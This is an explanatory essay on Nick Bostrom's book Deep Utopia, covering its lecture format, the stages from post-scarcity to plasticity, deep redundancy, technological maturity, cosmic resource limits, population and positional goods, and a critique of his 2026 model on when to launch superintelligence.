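# Technological maturity and the solved world in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

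## What the book supposes and what it sets aside

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (Ideapress, March 2024) is a book by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, he asks what human life would be for in a future where superintelligence exists, does what people want and operates under good government. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about how the development of AI might go wrong.

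On his page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks the reader to suppose that people develop superintelligence "safely and ethically" and make good use of its powers. Human labour then becomes obsolete, no practical purpose needs human effort, and human nature becomes malleable. In an earlier version of the page (2024), Bostrom writes that human nature becomes malleable at technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's control over nature is close to the maximum that could ever be achieved.

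*Deep Utopia* has an odd form for a philosophy book. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes an older version of Bostrom giving a week of lectures, one chapter to a day, while students interrupt, the power fails and a dean cuts a session short. Three friends who have gatecrashed the lectures discuss them afterwards at the public baths. The lecturer also gives out handouts and assigns readings, which are stories Bostrom wrote for the book. The blogger Scott Alexander describes two of these stories in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*. One is told in letters about a fox who wants to improve the woods and never gets very far. In the other, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees have to work out how to benefit an object that has no preferences.

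The book also has no thesis. Bostrom said so himself in an August 2024 podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, where he explained that he designed the book as an experience that would put readers in a position to think for themselves. Some readers wanted more. The economist Robin Hanson, in his collection of reviews, *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, quotes one who wanted predictions but found a survey of possible answers. Hammerton liked the playfulness but thought the experiment only partly successful. Bostrom mostly treats the future he describes as a premise to reason from, and spends much less effort arguing for it.

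### Five utopias, one above another

Bostrom reaches the premise in stages. *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith's reader review on the Times of Israel's blog site, lists five. The lowest is a utopia of government and culture, such as a feminist or Marxist one, which removes little beyond unfair distribution. Goods are still scarce and people still fall ill, but, in Alexander's gloss on these "shallow" utopias, the government shares out resources fairly and everyone gets good free health care.

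The second stage ends scarcity, and therefore hunger. Medieval peasants imagined such a place and called it the Land of Cockaigne. *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson's interview and review for The Independent, describes it as a land where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Anyone with a full refrigerator today already has the abundance of food those peasants imagined.

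Abundance does not by itself end work, which is why the end of work makes a third stage. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes expected that people four to eight times richer would scarcely need to work. Bostrom's rough estimate, in the Clearer Thinking interview, is that people work perhaps 25% less than they did, having taken most of their gains as extra consumption. In a post-work utopia the need to earn a living disappears because machines do the jobs. (Reviewers draw this line in different places. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* puts the label "post-scarcity" on a world where AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which on Smith's list is already the third stage.)

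Much of the public worry about AI and purpose goes no further than people losing their jobs. Bostrom calls this condition "shallow redundancy". Hammerton reports that Bostrom considers it a relatively superficial problem, which a culture of leisure could handle through hobbies, sport, art, conversation, and schools that prepare people for them.

Bostrom's real subject starts at the fourth, post-instrumental stage, where human effort has no practical use even outside work, a condition he calls "deep redundancy". Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't need a job but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would be clean before he noticed, and a pill or a swarm of tiny robots could keep him fitter than exercise could. Cuthbertson quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI that is a perfect substitute parent, so that parents who insisted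 on raising their child themselves would be slightly harming the child. In the interview, Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape, and wondered what would become of people without them.

In the fifth stage, plasticity, people can reshape their bodies and states of mind as well as their surroundings. The self is no longer fixed, so someone gloomy by temperament doesn't have to stay that way.

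Bostrom told Greenberg that "solved world" and "plastic world" are two different concepts. A solved world is one whose practical problems have been dealt with, so that almost nothing depends on human effort. In a plastic world, people can change their own psychology. In principle, either condition could exist without the other. People with today's minds could live in a solved world, though they might well be miserable, and people who could edit their own moods could live in a world that still had wars. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom as saying that perfect technology and plenty of capital will leave people either "bored out of our minds" or turned into "pleasure blobs". Boredom threatens people who enter the solved world with their present psychology. The pleasure blob becomes possible only once they can change that psychology. They could then make themselves content, and the difficulty would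 be whether contentment of that sort is worth having.

Bostrom told Greenberg that a solved world is not one in which every preference can be satisfied, and that some people would go on wanting more money without limit. He claims that working would not get them more, because AI would do everything better and more cheaply and hardly anyone would pay for human labour. Alexander goes further than Bostrom and describes a world with literally no problems, where anyone can do whatever they want.

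Bostrom does not think superintelligence is strictly necessary. With unlimited time, programmers could write separate software for every task in the economy and get most of the same results. But he thinks building one AI that can learn all the tasks is far easier, and so is how it would really happen. He said the solved world might come not long after machine intelligence arrives, if things go well. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* pictures the same world 1,000 or even 100,000 years off.

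### What he leaves out, and why

Bostrom names several problems that stand between the present and any such world, then sets them aside. He listed three for Greenberg, including alignment and governance. The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what people intend, and he sees it as a technical matter for people who are good at mathematics and computer science. The governance problem is how to ensure that people use powerful AI mostly for good and do not fight or oppress one another with it. He expects no clever answer to the governance problem, only continuous effort by a great many people. The two overlap, since it may take regulation to get alignment solved in time and to make developers apply the solution.

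Another issue is the ethics of digital minds, which run on computers and may matter morally. Someone has to work out which of them have morally relevant attributes, and then people have to care about the answer and institutions have to act on it.

Bostrom sets all this aside because otherwise nobody gets as far as asking "What then?" He said somebody should probably ask that at some point, even though we should spend most of our time on getting there and not destroying ourselves first. He doesn't think the question is urgent for most people. The Kirkus review *Deep Utopia* quotes his definition of the problem of utopia as "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems", along with his remark that the world seems in no danger of running out of woe.

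Bostrom also sets aside the benefit of getting rid of all the bad things in human and animal life, so that he can look at what positive values might be left. In the interview he said that this benefit would possibly be reason enough to want such a future. Because the book leaves out both the largest downside and the largest benefit, it can't serve as a case for or against building superintelligence. Bostrom seems to agree. He said, "The book isn't trying to sell utopia," and later reminded listeners that he was not advocating the AI companions he had just described.

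Hammerton quotes Bostrom's hope that the subject of a solved world can work as a "philosophical particle accelerator", creating extreme conditions that reveal the basic constituents of our values. Take parenting as an example. A parent's care is useful to the child and may also be good in itself, and because the two now always come together, it is hard to tell how much of the value lies in each. If a machine could do the useful part better, any reason a parent still had to do it personally would come from the care being good in itself. Arena Magazine reports that, under this test, many activities that people believe they value for their own sake turn out to owe much of their appeal to being useful.

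A second aim is more practical. Bostrom told Greenberg that the book has a "secret purpose", which is to give some future group (in an AI lab, a government, or a wider public process) something to read before it deliberates about what the long-term future should contain. This aim depends more on whether the premise is realistic, because a briefing for people about to make a decision should describe options they might actually have. A thought experiment about values can be informative even if nobody ever lives in a solved world, just as physicists learn from collisions that hardly ever happen around us. Hammerton complains that Bostrom raises these motives at the start and never returns to them, so many readers may come away unconvinced that deep redundancy deserves 500 pages.

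Bostrom still believed in the risks that the book sets aside. Greenberg asked whether recent progress in AI had changed his view of what he wrote in *Superintelligence*. He answered that the book had held up really well and that he had not changed his mind, though the details were now clearer and he was a bit surprised by how human-like the systems were. When Cuthbertson asked whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, he said, "We're moving towards both, rapidly."

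### One bracket reopened

Two years later, Bostrom (2026) took up the risk of catastrophe directly in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In it, he considers when people now alive should want superintelligence launched, given that it might kill them all. He compares their position to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass, which he thinks is a better comparison than the usual one with Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will do so anyway. About 170,000 people already die every day. Levy (2026), in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, an interview for WIRED, called the paper "quite a leap" from Bostrom's earlier dark musings.

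His simplest model offers two choices, launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy (roughly 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate a person can expect 1/0.0007 more years, or roughly 1,400. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

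(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives a chance of survival, 1 − x, of more than about 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and people gain only 20 years, for a total of 60. The same calculation then gives a limit of one in three. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to two in three.

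The later models in the paper drop the all-or-nothing choice and let safety research reduce the risk during a delay, while people go on dying. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls, and so does very slow progress because waiting barely reduces it. If people care less about years in the far future, the best date generally moves later. For many settings, Bostrom recommends advancing quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

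The basic calculation faces a serious objection. An x of 97% can mean a 97% chance that everybody dies, or it can mean that 97% of people, chosen by lot, are certain to die so that the other 3% can live very long lives. Each person's expected remaining life is the same in both cases, so under a model that counts nothing else, either both bargains are acceptable or neither is. Hardly anyone would accept the second. Yet it is arguably better than the first, because the surviving 3% could have children and continue the species, while the first will most likely end it. In one of his refinements, Bostrom lets the value of extra years taper off. This lowers the threshold but still treats the two bargains alike, since each person faces the same odds in both.

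Killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a dangerous technology go ahead, but the calculation doesn't account for that difference. The inequality shows only whether the life expectancy of living people goes up, and getting from that to an acceptable level of risk requires further argument. Bostrom does draw a conclusion about acceptable risk in his abstract, at least from the standpoint of existing people, writing that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, though they could change the answer completely. He notes that his 2003 paper shows that, once future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction or a comparable disaster less likely.

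Much of what *Deep Utopia* sets aside is also set aside here. In the simple model, x covers only a launch that kills everyone. If a few people used obedient AI to oppress everyone else, and the oppressed lived for 1,400 years, the outcome would count as a complete success. Bostrom also leaves out digital minds with moral status, which he lists among "arcane" considerations along with aliens and theology.

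IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports the 1,400-year lifespan but notes that the figure is hypothetical and has no clinical evidence behind it. It is an actuarial calculation for people who stop ageing but still die of accidents, infections and suicide about as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now. Bostrom calls that assumption conservative, partly because it leaves out the possibility of copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups.

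## What people could do at technological maturity, and to themselves

Bostrom gives a long list of things he thinks a sufficiently advanced civilisation could have, including backup copies of minds. He bases the list on the idea of technological maturity, which he developed years before *Deep Utopia* while writing about how humanity might destroy itself.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He made "potential" less vague in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) with the idea of technological maturity, which covers both economic productivity and control over nature. On this account, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out, for example by stagnating permanently below maturity or by reaching it under a regime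 so bad and so entrenched that the achievement is worth very little.

Bostrom also uses the term in his simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three claims is true. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the first as the possibility that almost all civilisations at our stage go extinct before they reach technological maturity. Neither this argument nor the work on existential risk depends on when a civilisation reaches maturity, even if it takes a million years. The same is true of *Deep Utopia*, whose mature civilisation could be "years or millennia away", according to The Independent.

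The definition by itself implies very little about what people could do, because some maximum must exist whatever the laws of nature are. If those laws ruled out any cure for ageing, the members of a mature civilisation would grow old and die. The substantial claim is that the maximum is far above anything people can do now. The best argument for this is probably that nature has already produced much of what Bostrom wants. A healthy 20-year-old has a human body with very little age-related damage, and anyone who speaks Portuguese has a brain whose connections encode Portuguese. Physics evidently allows both, so the remaining problem is how to get from one arrangement of matter to another.

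Bostrom expects superintelligence to find such ways much sooner than people would. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) pointed out that every invention and theory so far has had to come from a human mind. He wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, machines that think better than people would speed up every field at once. According to Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of his July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Bostrom described superintelligence as a force multiplier for all transformative technologies and agreed that it could emerge within a few years.

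Even if superintelligence arrives soon, technological maturity could come much later, because some research depends on slow experiments. A trial of an anti-ageing drug, for example, has to wait for its subjects to age. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody knows by how much.

Bostrom can treat superintelligence as dispensable in principle because AI affects when technological maturity arrives much more than what is possible once it does. Physics sets the same upper limit on technology whoever does the engineering, though a few tasks may be too intricate for unaided humans to complete in any realistic length of time.

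### What each power rests on

Automated production needs the fewest new assumptions. It requires machines that can do whatever human workers do at a lower cost, and the workers already show that the tasks are physically possible. The *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Bayesian Investor describes the point at which hiring people stops making sense, when robots understand the task better, work faster and cost less than a human worker's food. Alexander's *Book Review* describes a person whispering a request for a five-hundred-storey palace, which swarms of microscopic robots then build. That scenario also requires very cheap construction at a tiny scale, and is much more speculative.

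A cure for ageing rests on the view that ageing is a biological process that medicine could slow or repair. Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing the neurons an Alzheimer's patient has lost, killing every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restoring joints and arteries to a youthful condition. He was already arguing for a cure in 2008, when his *Letter from Utopia* had a being from the future urge present-day humans to train their "biggest gun" on ageing, as part of the first of three transformations they would need. According to Shortform, he told Rogan that medicine treats one disease after another and neglects the root cause. He also thought that people who lived for thousands of years would need better memories and more flexible minds to avoid stagnating.

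There are two routes to perfect virtual reality. Engineers could replace the signals a living brain receives from the eyes, ears and skin with artificial ones, which would take an extremely fine interface with the nervous system. Or people could upload themselves, so that they and their surroundings were both software. Alexander imagines the second route, with a benevolent superintelligence that has uploaded everyone and people who change their material conditions as easily as their desktop wallpaper.

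Uploading a mind means scanning a brain in great detail, turning the scan into a working model and running the model on a powerful enough computer. These steps are very demanding engineering, but uploading also rests on the philosophical premise that a mind depends on the pattern of activity in a brain and not on what the brain is made of, so that the right computation would be conscious. No natural example settles whether this is true, whereas young people and Portuguese speakers show that youth and knowledge of Portuguese are possible.

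Space settlement needs spacecraft that can survive very long journeys and machines that can build from whatever they find on arrival. In a review of the book, Calum Chace describes a solved world in which humanity is calmly spreading into the cosmos and its population is growing exponentially, though he finds the whole assumption implausible. Arena Magazine recalls an older estimate of Bostrom's that every second of delay in colonising space is equivalent to losing 10²⁹ human lives. He reached a number that large only by counting minds running on computers powered by stars. For anyone who doubts that such minds would be people, the figure is far smaller, though still enormous.

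### Changing oneself

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel illustrates massive control over the physical environment with the example of someone who turns a mountain into a pile of candy by waving a wand. Autopotency is a similar power to redesign one's own body, mind and inner states. *New Book Summary*, from the site ToSummarise, includes it among the things people could have at technological maturity.

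A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital analgesia. They often have health problems, because nothing makes them let go of a hot pan or rest a damaged joint. Anyone who wants to get rid of pain therefore needs another way to protect the body. One way is to make the surroundings safer. Bostrom's more ambitious proposal, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book Review*, is an "exoskin", a layer of nanotech sensors, too thin to see or feel, that monitors the surface of the skin for anything harmful. If someone puts a hand on a hot plate, the mechanism contracts the muscle fibres and pulls the hand back, preventing a serious burn without causing any pain.

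The body already does part of this without pain. In the withdrawal reflex, a signal runs through the spinal cord and the hand starts to move before the person feels anything. But pain also keeps people off a broken ankle for weeks and alerts them to problems that no sensor on the skin would detect, such as an inflamed appendix. An exoskin that seized the leg muscles each time its owner tried to walk on the ankle would restrain the owner rather than solve the problem. To do without pain in these cases, people would have to know about the damage and want to act on it without suffering. That would require changing how their motives work, which is a much deeper alteration than coating their skin.

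Learning by direct editing of the brain goes deeper still. Hammerton reports that Bostrom gives it a five-page handout, complete with footnotes. Bostrom went through the stages in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), after the interviewer, Johnathan Bi, recalled that the book treats it as potentially one of the hardest technologies to create. To install a skill directly, a machine would have to

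1. read how the person's synapses (the connections between neurons) are currently configured, which could mean millions, billions or trillions of them;
2. interpret what all those synapses now encode;
3. work out how to change them so that they also encode the new skill, without spoiling what is already there or altering the personality too much;
4. physically make every one of the changes.

The number of synapses alone is a reason to think people couldn't do this by hand. A technician who examined one synapse a second would need more than 30,000 years to get through a trillion. The second and third steps are probably harder, because brains don't store information in a standard format. Two people who both speak Portuguese store it in different patterns of connections, and the connections that hold one memory also help to hold others. So nobody could simply copy the language from one brain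 to another, and each edit would have to be worked out for one particular brain. Bostrom told Bi that it "definitely seems like a task for mature superintelligence". Until then, he said, the best way to get fairly fine control over what happens in your brain is the traditional one of reading, thinking, talking and meditating.

Ten years earlier, Bostrom was sceptical about a related idea, that brain implants could produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists his reasons for thinking this unlikely: implants carry substantial health risks, our existing ways of getting information in and out of the brain are hard to compete with, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He hasn't obviously changed his mind since, because in *Deep Utopia* superintelligence already exists and can do the editing.

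Still, the four steps specify what would have to be done without showing that anyone could do it. The existence of fluent speakers proves that a brain can hold Portuguese, but it doesn't prove that a machine could put the language into an adult brain overnight and leave everything else unchanged.

### From losing the job to losing the reason

Automation alone is enough for shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid work. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book Review*, Bostrom thinks it unclear whether automating most but not all human labour would raise or lower wages, so people could go on earning well until machines took over the last few tasks. He also points out that unemployment need not be seen as failure, since most of us count retirement and the end of child labour as progress.

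A few jobs might last longer. Chace reports that Bostrom suggests customers may want some services from a conscious being, or from one with moral status, and adds that conscious machines would then take those jobs too. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. There the demand is specifically for a human being, so a conscious machine wouldn't meet it. These exceptions could keep some people in work, but hardly a whole population.

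Someone who has lost a job can still run to stay fit, study Portuguese to speak it, or practise the piano to play well. Rich people today have the same reasons to do these things. They can pay others to cook, clean and drive, but they can't pay anyone to be fit for them, because fitness is a state of their own body and effort is still the main way to reach it. Autopotency would make that effort unnecessary. Robots would keep people fit, so people would run only if they enjoyed it, and brain editing, as Hammerton notes, would make study pointless.

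This is deep redundancy, and not all of it depends on changing people. Chace includes shopping, gardening and browsing for antiques among the pastimes that AI would make feel pointless. For shopping, a machine would only need to be better than you at picking things you like. In each case, a person does something to get a result, and if a machine can provide the same result with less trouble or risk, the practical reason for doing it oneself disappears. This argument fails when doing the activity is part of the result. Bostrom's example on Clearer Thinking is golf, since picking up the ball and placing it in each of 18 holes doesn't count as playing.

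If people no longer had practical reasons for what they do, they would lose what Bostrom compared to an exoskeleton. Someone who gets up at seven for work, walks on a doctor's advice and studies for an exam has a day structured mostly by outside demands. Bostrom stresses that every human who has ever lived has had such needs. That makes it hard to predict what people would be like without them. Aristocrats and pensioners are the closest examples, but they are free of only some of these needs.

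### Which changes, and who is left afterwards

An autopotent person could try to replace the shell with something internal, such as more curiosity or self-discipline. But they could have the power to make such changes without knowing which ones to make. Chace describes an example that Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). A character called Peer has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs, and he still exults after carving hundreds of thousands of them. Autopotency has ended his boredom, but Bostrom considers his life boring all the same. Asking Peer whether the edit was a good one doesn't help, because the edit determined his answer. His earlier self would be a more independent judge, but had never felt what Peer feels about chair legs. Any edit to what people want has this difficulty, since it also changes the standard they will later use to judge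 it.

Some changes may be unwise simply because they use something up. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with extremely long lives might not want to learn the answers to all the great questions at once. Ignorance could become scarce, so they might save some of it like a rare champagne. Alexander wonders whether people who regret learning the truth about God could have the knowledge erased and their IQ lowered to 100 so that they couldn't work it out again.

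Refusing every change is also a gamble. Shortform reports that Bostrom compares our present way of being to sitting in a janitor's closet inside a massive cathedral. If that is even roughly right, people who decline to be altered are turning down experiences they can't imagine. In Bostrom's story about the space heater, the trustees give the heater an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. In Alexander's account, a character asks at the end whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had asked, early on, to have the AI disconnected and stay a space heater. The heater couldn't have asked for anything until it had a mind, and agreeing to this request would have removed the mind that made its wishes count.

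Bostrom's third step forbids changing the personality "too much", and measuring synapses can't determine how much that is. The condition seems easy to meet when the edit teaches someone Portuguese. It is harder to meet with Bi's other example, the experience of becoming a good parent, because raising a child normally changes people. An edit that left the personality exactly as it was might not supply what parents learn. Supplying all of it might require adding memories of a child who never existed.

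Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that our goals and our picture of ourselves depend on our present circumstances, which is why a radically different life can feel like somebody else's. If we move too far from those circumstances, we in some sense lose ourselves. Yet most adults have almost nothing in common with the five-year-olds they used to be, and nobody thinks the five-year-old has died. If people survive slow change, they should also survive a long series of small edits, even if the person at the end would be unrecognisable to the one at the start. It is less clear whether they would survive if a machine made all the same edits in one night. Uploading is even harder to judge, because if the scan left the original brain alive, there would be two people with the same memories and the same claim to the name, and at most one of them could be the person who had agreed to it.

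## The limits that remain

Bostrom accepts that even a mature civilisation would face limits. According to *New Book Summary*, his book names physical limits and others that come from the nature of our values, such as the scarcity of status. If two people woke up with the same memories, for example, no technology could make both of them the sole owner of their old name.

### Matter, energy and light

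The matter and energy within anyone's reach are finite, and nothing travels faster than light. Someone who sent a question to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would wait about five million years for a reply, however advanced their technology. The universe is also expanding, which makes the most distant galaxies permanently inaccessible. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates that probes from Earth could still reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

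In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how much computation a civilisation could perform with resources on this scale. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, puts his estimate at least at about 10⁸⁵ operations, enough to emulate 10⁵⁸ human lives at 10²⁷ operations each.

The estimate assumes that a mature civilisation can build von Neumann probes, machines that travel to other stars and copy themselves using material they find there. *How big is the cosmic endowment* has them travelling at 50% or 99% of the speed of light. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, describes earlier work that found a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send such probes to every reachable galaxy.

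The estimate also depends on how much computing each star can power. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a computer that captured all of it and ran at the limit could erase roughly 10⁴⁷ bits a second. If 10²⁰ stars each gave off as much energy as the Sun for 10¹⁸ seconds (about 30 billion years), such computers could erase roughly 10⁸⁵ bits in total. Arbital uses 10⁴² operations per second for each star, which gives a total of 10⁸⁰, a hundred thousand times less.

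Anyone who doubts that an emulation would be a person can count biological lives instead. Bostrom supposes that 10% of stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living for a century. With Arbital's number of stars, that comes to about 4 × 10³⁵ lives. Bostrom thinks this figure is far too low because a civilisation could take uninhabitable planets apart and build Earth-like ones from the material, as *How big is the cosmic endowment* explains.

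A civilisation could get far more computation out of its energy supply by waiting, because Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilisation that slept until the far future could get up to 10³⁰ times as much computation out of the same energy. The background radiation is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In around 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen below a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by the expansion of the universe. The ratio of these two temperatures gives the factor of 10³⁰.

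Erasing a bit will always take some minimum amount of energy. Computers can avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly, without erasing anything, but they still have to erase bits when they correct errors or clear new memory. A civilisation with finite energy can therefore erase only a finite number of bits, however long it waits. Sandberg and colleagues add that its distant parts will eventually lose contact with one another. If people care most about knowledge shared across the whole civilisation, they gain much less from settling beyond their own supercluster of galaxies.

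Most people would never notice limits as remote as these, but they would notice a shortage of land. The Economist points out that a society with superintelligence but no space settlement could be fantastically rich and still spend much of its wealth on housing, as rich countries do today. Land in the most desirable places would stay scarce even if robots made construction cheap.

### Room for everyone's descendants

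At the end of the eighteenth century, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until it uses up the gains from better production, leaving people about as poor as before. Expanding into space would not solve this problem, even though settlers could keep finding new resources. The following illustration, which is not from *Deep Utopia*, shows why.

Suppose settlers leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After t years they have reached everything within t light years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. Suppose also that the population grows by 1% a year. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, the two grow by these factors:

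Resources: (10,000 / 1,000)³ = 1,000

Population: 1.01⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10³⁸

Resources per person therefore fall by a factor of about 8 × 10³⁵. If there were 8 billion people in year 1,000, the bodies of their descendants in year 10,000 would weigh about as much as a hundred million Milky Ways.

Slower population growth only postpones the problem. A volume proportional to t³ grows at a yearly rate of 3/t, which is 1% in year 300 and 0.03% in year 10,000. With 1% population growth, resources per person rise for the first 300 years and then fall. With 0.01% growth, the turning point comes after 30,000 years. Real settlers would do worse, because they would travel more slowly than light and our galaxy is a fairly thin disc with little above or below it.

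Digital minds could multiply much faster, since copying one takes only the file and a computer to run it on. Smith quotes Bostrom's older essay *The World in 2050*, which says that even rapid space colonisation "will not be able to keep up with a free-breeding population of uploads".

None of this means that 1% growth will happen, and birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to keep the population steady. But if even one group keeps growing, it will eventually outnumber everyone else. Schwitzgebel builds an evolutionary argument on this possibility in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*. Lasting abundance therefore needs a limit on reproduction that applies to everybody. Smith reports that Bostrom reaches much the same conclusion in the book, arguing that nations have to control population together because land is finite.

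That takes a great deal of coordination. Bostrom calls a world that is coordinated at the highest level, and so can settle its global conflicts, a "singleton". On Clearer Thinking he said that if a singleton ever forms, the most likely cause is the arrival of advanced AI, either because one actor gains enough power to impose itself on the world or because new technologies make it easier to cooperate. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, interviewed in *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, thinks a singleton might help prevent extinction but warns that quite a lot of value could be lost if it took away people's autonomy.

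The speed of light also makes timing important. If a colony 1,000 light years away broke a rule, a government on Earth would hear of it a thousand years later, and its response would take at least another thousand to arrive. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before the settlers leave could still hold, especially if those decisions are self-enforcing. Bostrom seems to have a similar worry about acting too late. Smith quotes his warning that some manoeuvres may have to come before technological progress "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them".

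In Bayesian Investor's *Book Review*, Peter McCluskey complains that Bostrom brings up Malthus but gives too little analysis for readers to guess whether there is a good answer. McCluskey doesn't consider Malthus a strong argument against utopia, but he objects that readers can't tell how uncomfortable the trade-offs will be.

In a population that stays at 8 billion, births have to equal deaths. If people lived for 1,400 years on average, there could be about 6 million births a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. Couples could still have two children each, but only two in 1,400 years, and most people would hardly ever see a child. If nobody died, there could be no births. Many people might accept this in return for such long lives, but it would still be a real loss. Settling space would relax the limit only slightly and for a while.

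### Wishes that can't all come true

On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs another 20 metres to get back in front, and this can go on indefinitely. Economic growth can't satisfy both billionaires, however long their yachts become, because only one yacht can be the biggest.

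The longest yacht is a positional good, whose value lies in having more or ranking higher than others. If two billionaires each want to own the longest yacht, even a solved world couldn't grant both wishes, because only one yacht can be the longest, however much they build.

Positional goods may matter more as people get richer. The Economist cites Fred Hirsch, an economist who argued in 1977 that as people get more of everything else, a growing share of what they want is positional. Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Deep Utopia* includes some related wishes that needn't involve rank, such as owning a unique work of art or being the only person somebody loves.

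Society could try to give everyone high status by adding new ranks at the bottom indefinitely. Shortform reports that this fails because it needs exponential population growth, which brings back the problem of limited space. Machines might fill the lower ranks, but outranking a machine that feels nothing would probably satisfy very few people. If the machines had feelings, people would have created them in order to look down on them.

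A better solution might be to stop competing. The Economist reports Bostrom's view that some competition is a failure of coordination, and that everyone would have time for better things if they all agreed to give it up. Autopotency allows a more drastic solution, in which two billionaires competing over yachts edit out their interest in them. But if only one did this, the other would get what he wanted, so each has a reason to wait for the other to do it first.

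Other people's choices are a further limit. If Anna wants Ben to marry her and Ben doesn't want to, at least one of them will be disappointed. A despot could overrule Ben, but not everyone can have that power. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel says that Bostrom discusses both positional goods and control over others but underplays their importance.

People who can't get what they want may also try to take it by force. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Deep Utopia* lists the balance between offensive and defensive capabilities among the technological unknowns Bostrom considers. Technological maturity doesn't guarantee defenders the advantage, because attackers have mature technology too. If attack were much cheaper than defence, people might have to spend much of their wealth on protection, or accept very close surveillance of anyone who could do serious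 damage.

In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space depends on distance. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A target on Mars would have months to move out of a missile's way. Better engines could make whole solar systems easy to attack again, but at the largest scale the expansion of the universe keeps enemies apart. That does little to protect people who want to stay on Earth. Sandberg concludes that the balance between attack and defense is very unclear and depends partly on physics.

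### What would wrong someone, and what only one person can give

Some things would be possible at technological maturity but wrong to do. Shortform reports that Bostrom's limits include deontological moral constraints, which are duties that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better result, and the need to protect others from unacceptable risk. For example, a hobbyist might be able to design new viruses at home, but the danger to the neighbours would be a good reason to forbid it.

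Bostrom discusses a less obvious case involving the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that can give its user any experience they like. Suppose the user wants a long and deep love affair. A simple puppet might be enough for a brief conversation, but Shortform reports that such a relationship may be possible only with a simulated character complex enough to have moral status. That character might not return the user's feelings, and if it would be wrong to force it to, the user can't have the experience.

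The designers could try to avoid this by making a character who was certain to fall in love. Nobody would have to force anyone after the machine was switched on, but the designers would have made a person to order and ruled out refusal in advance. It is hard to say whether that wrongs the character, and the designers couldn't settle the question with better engineering.

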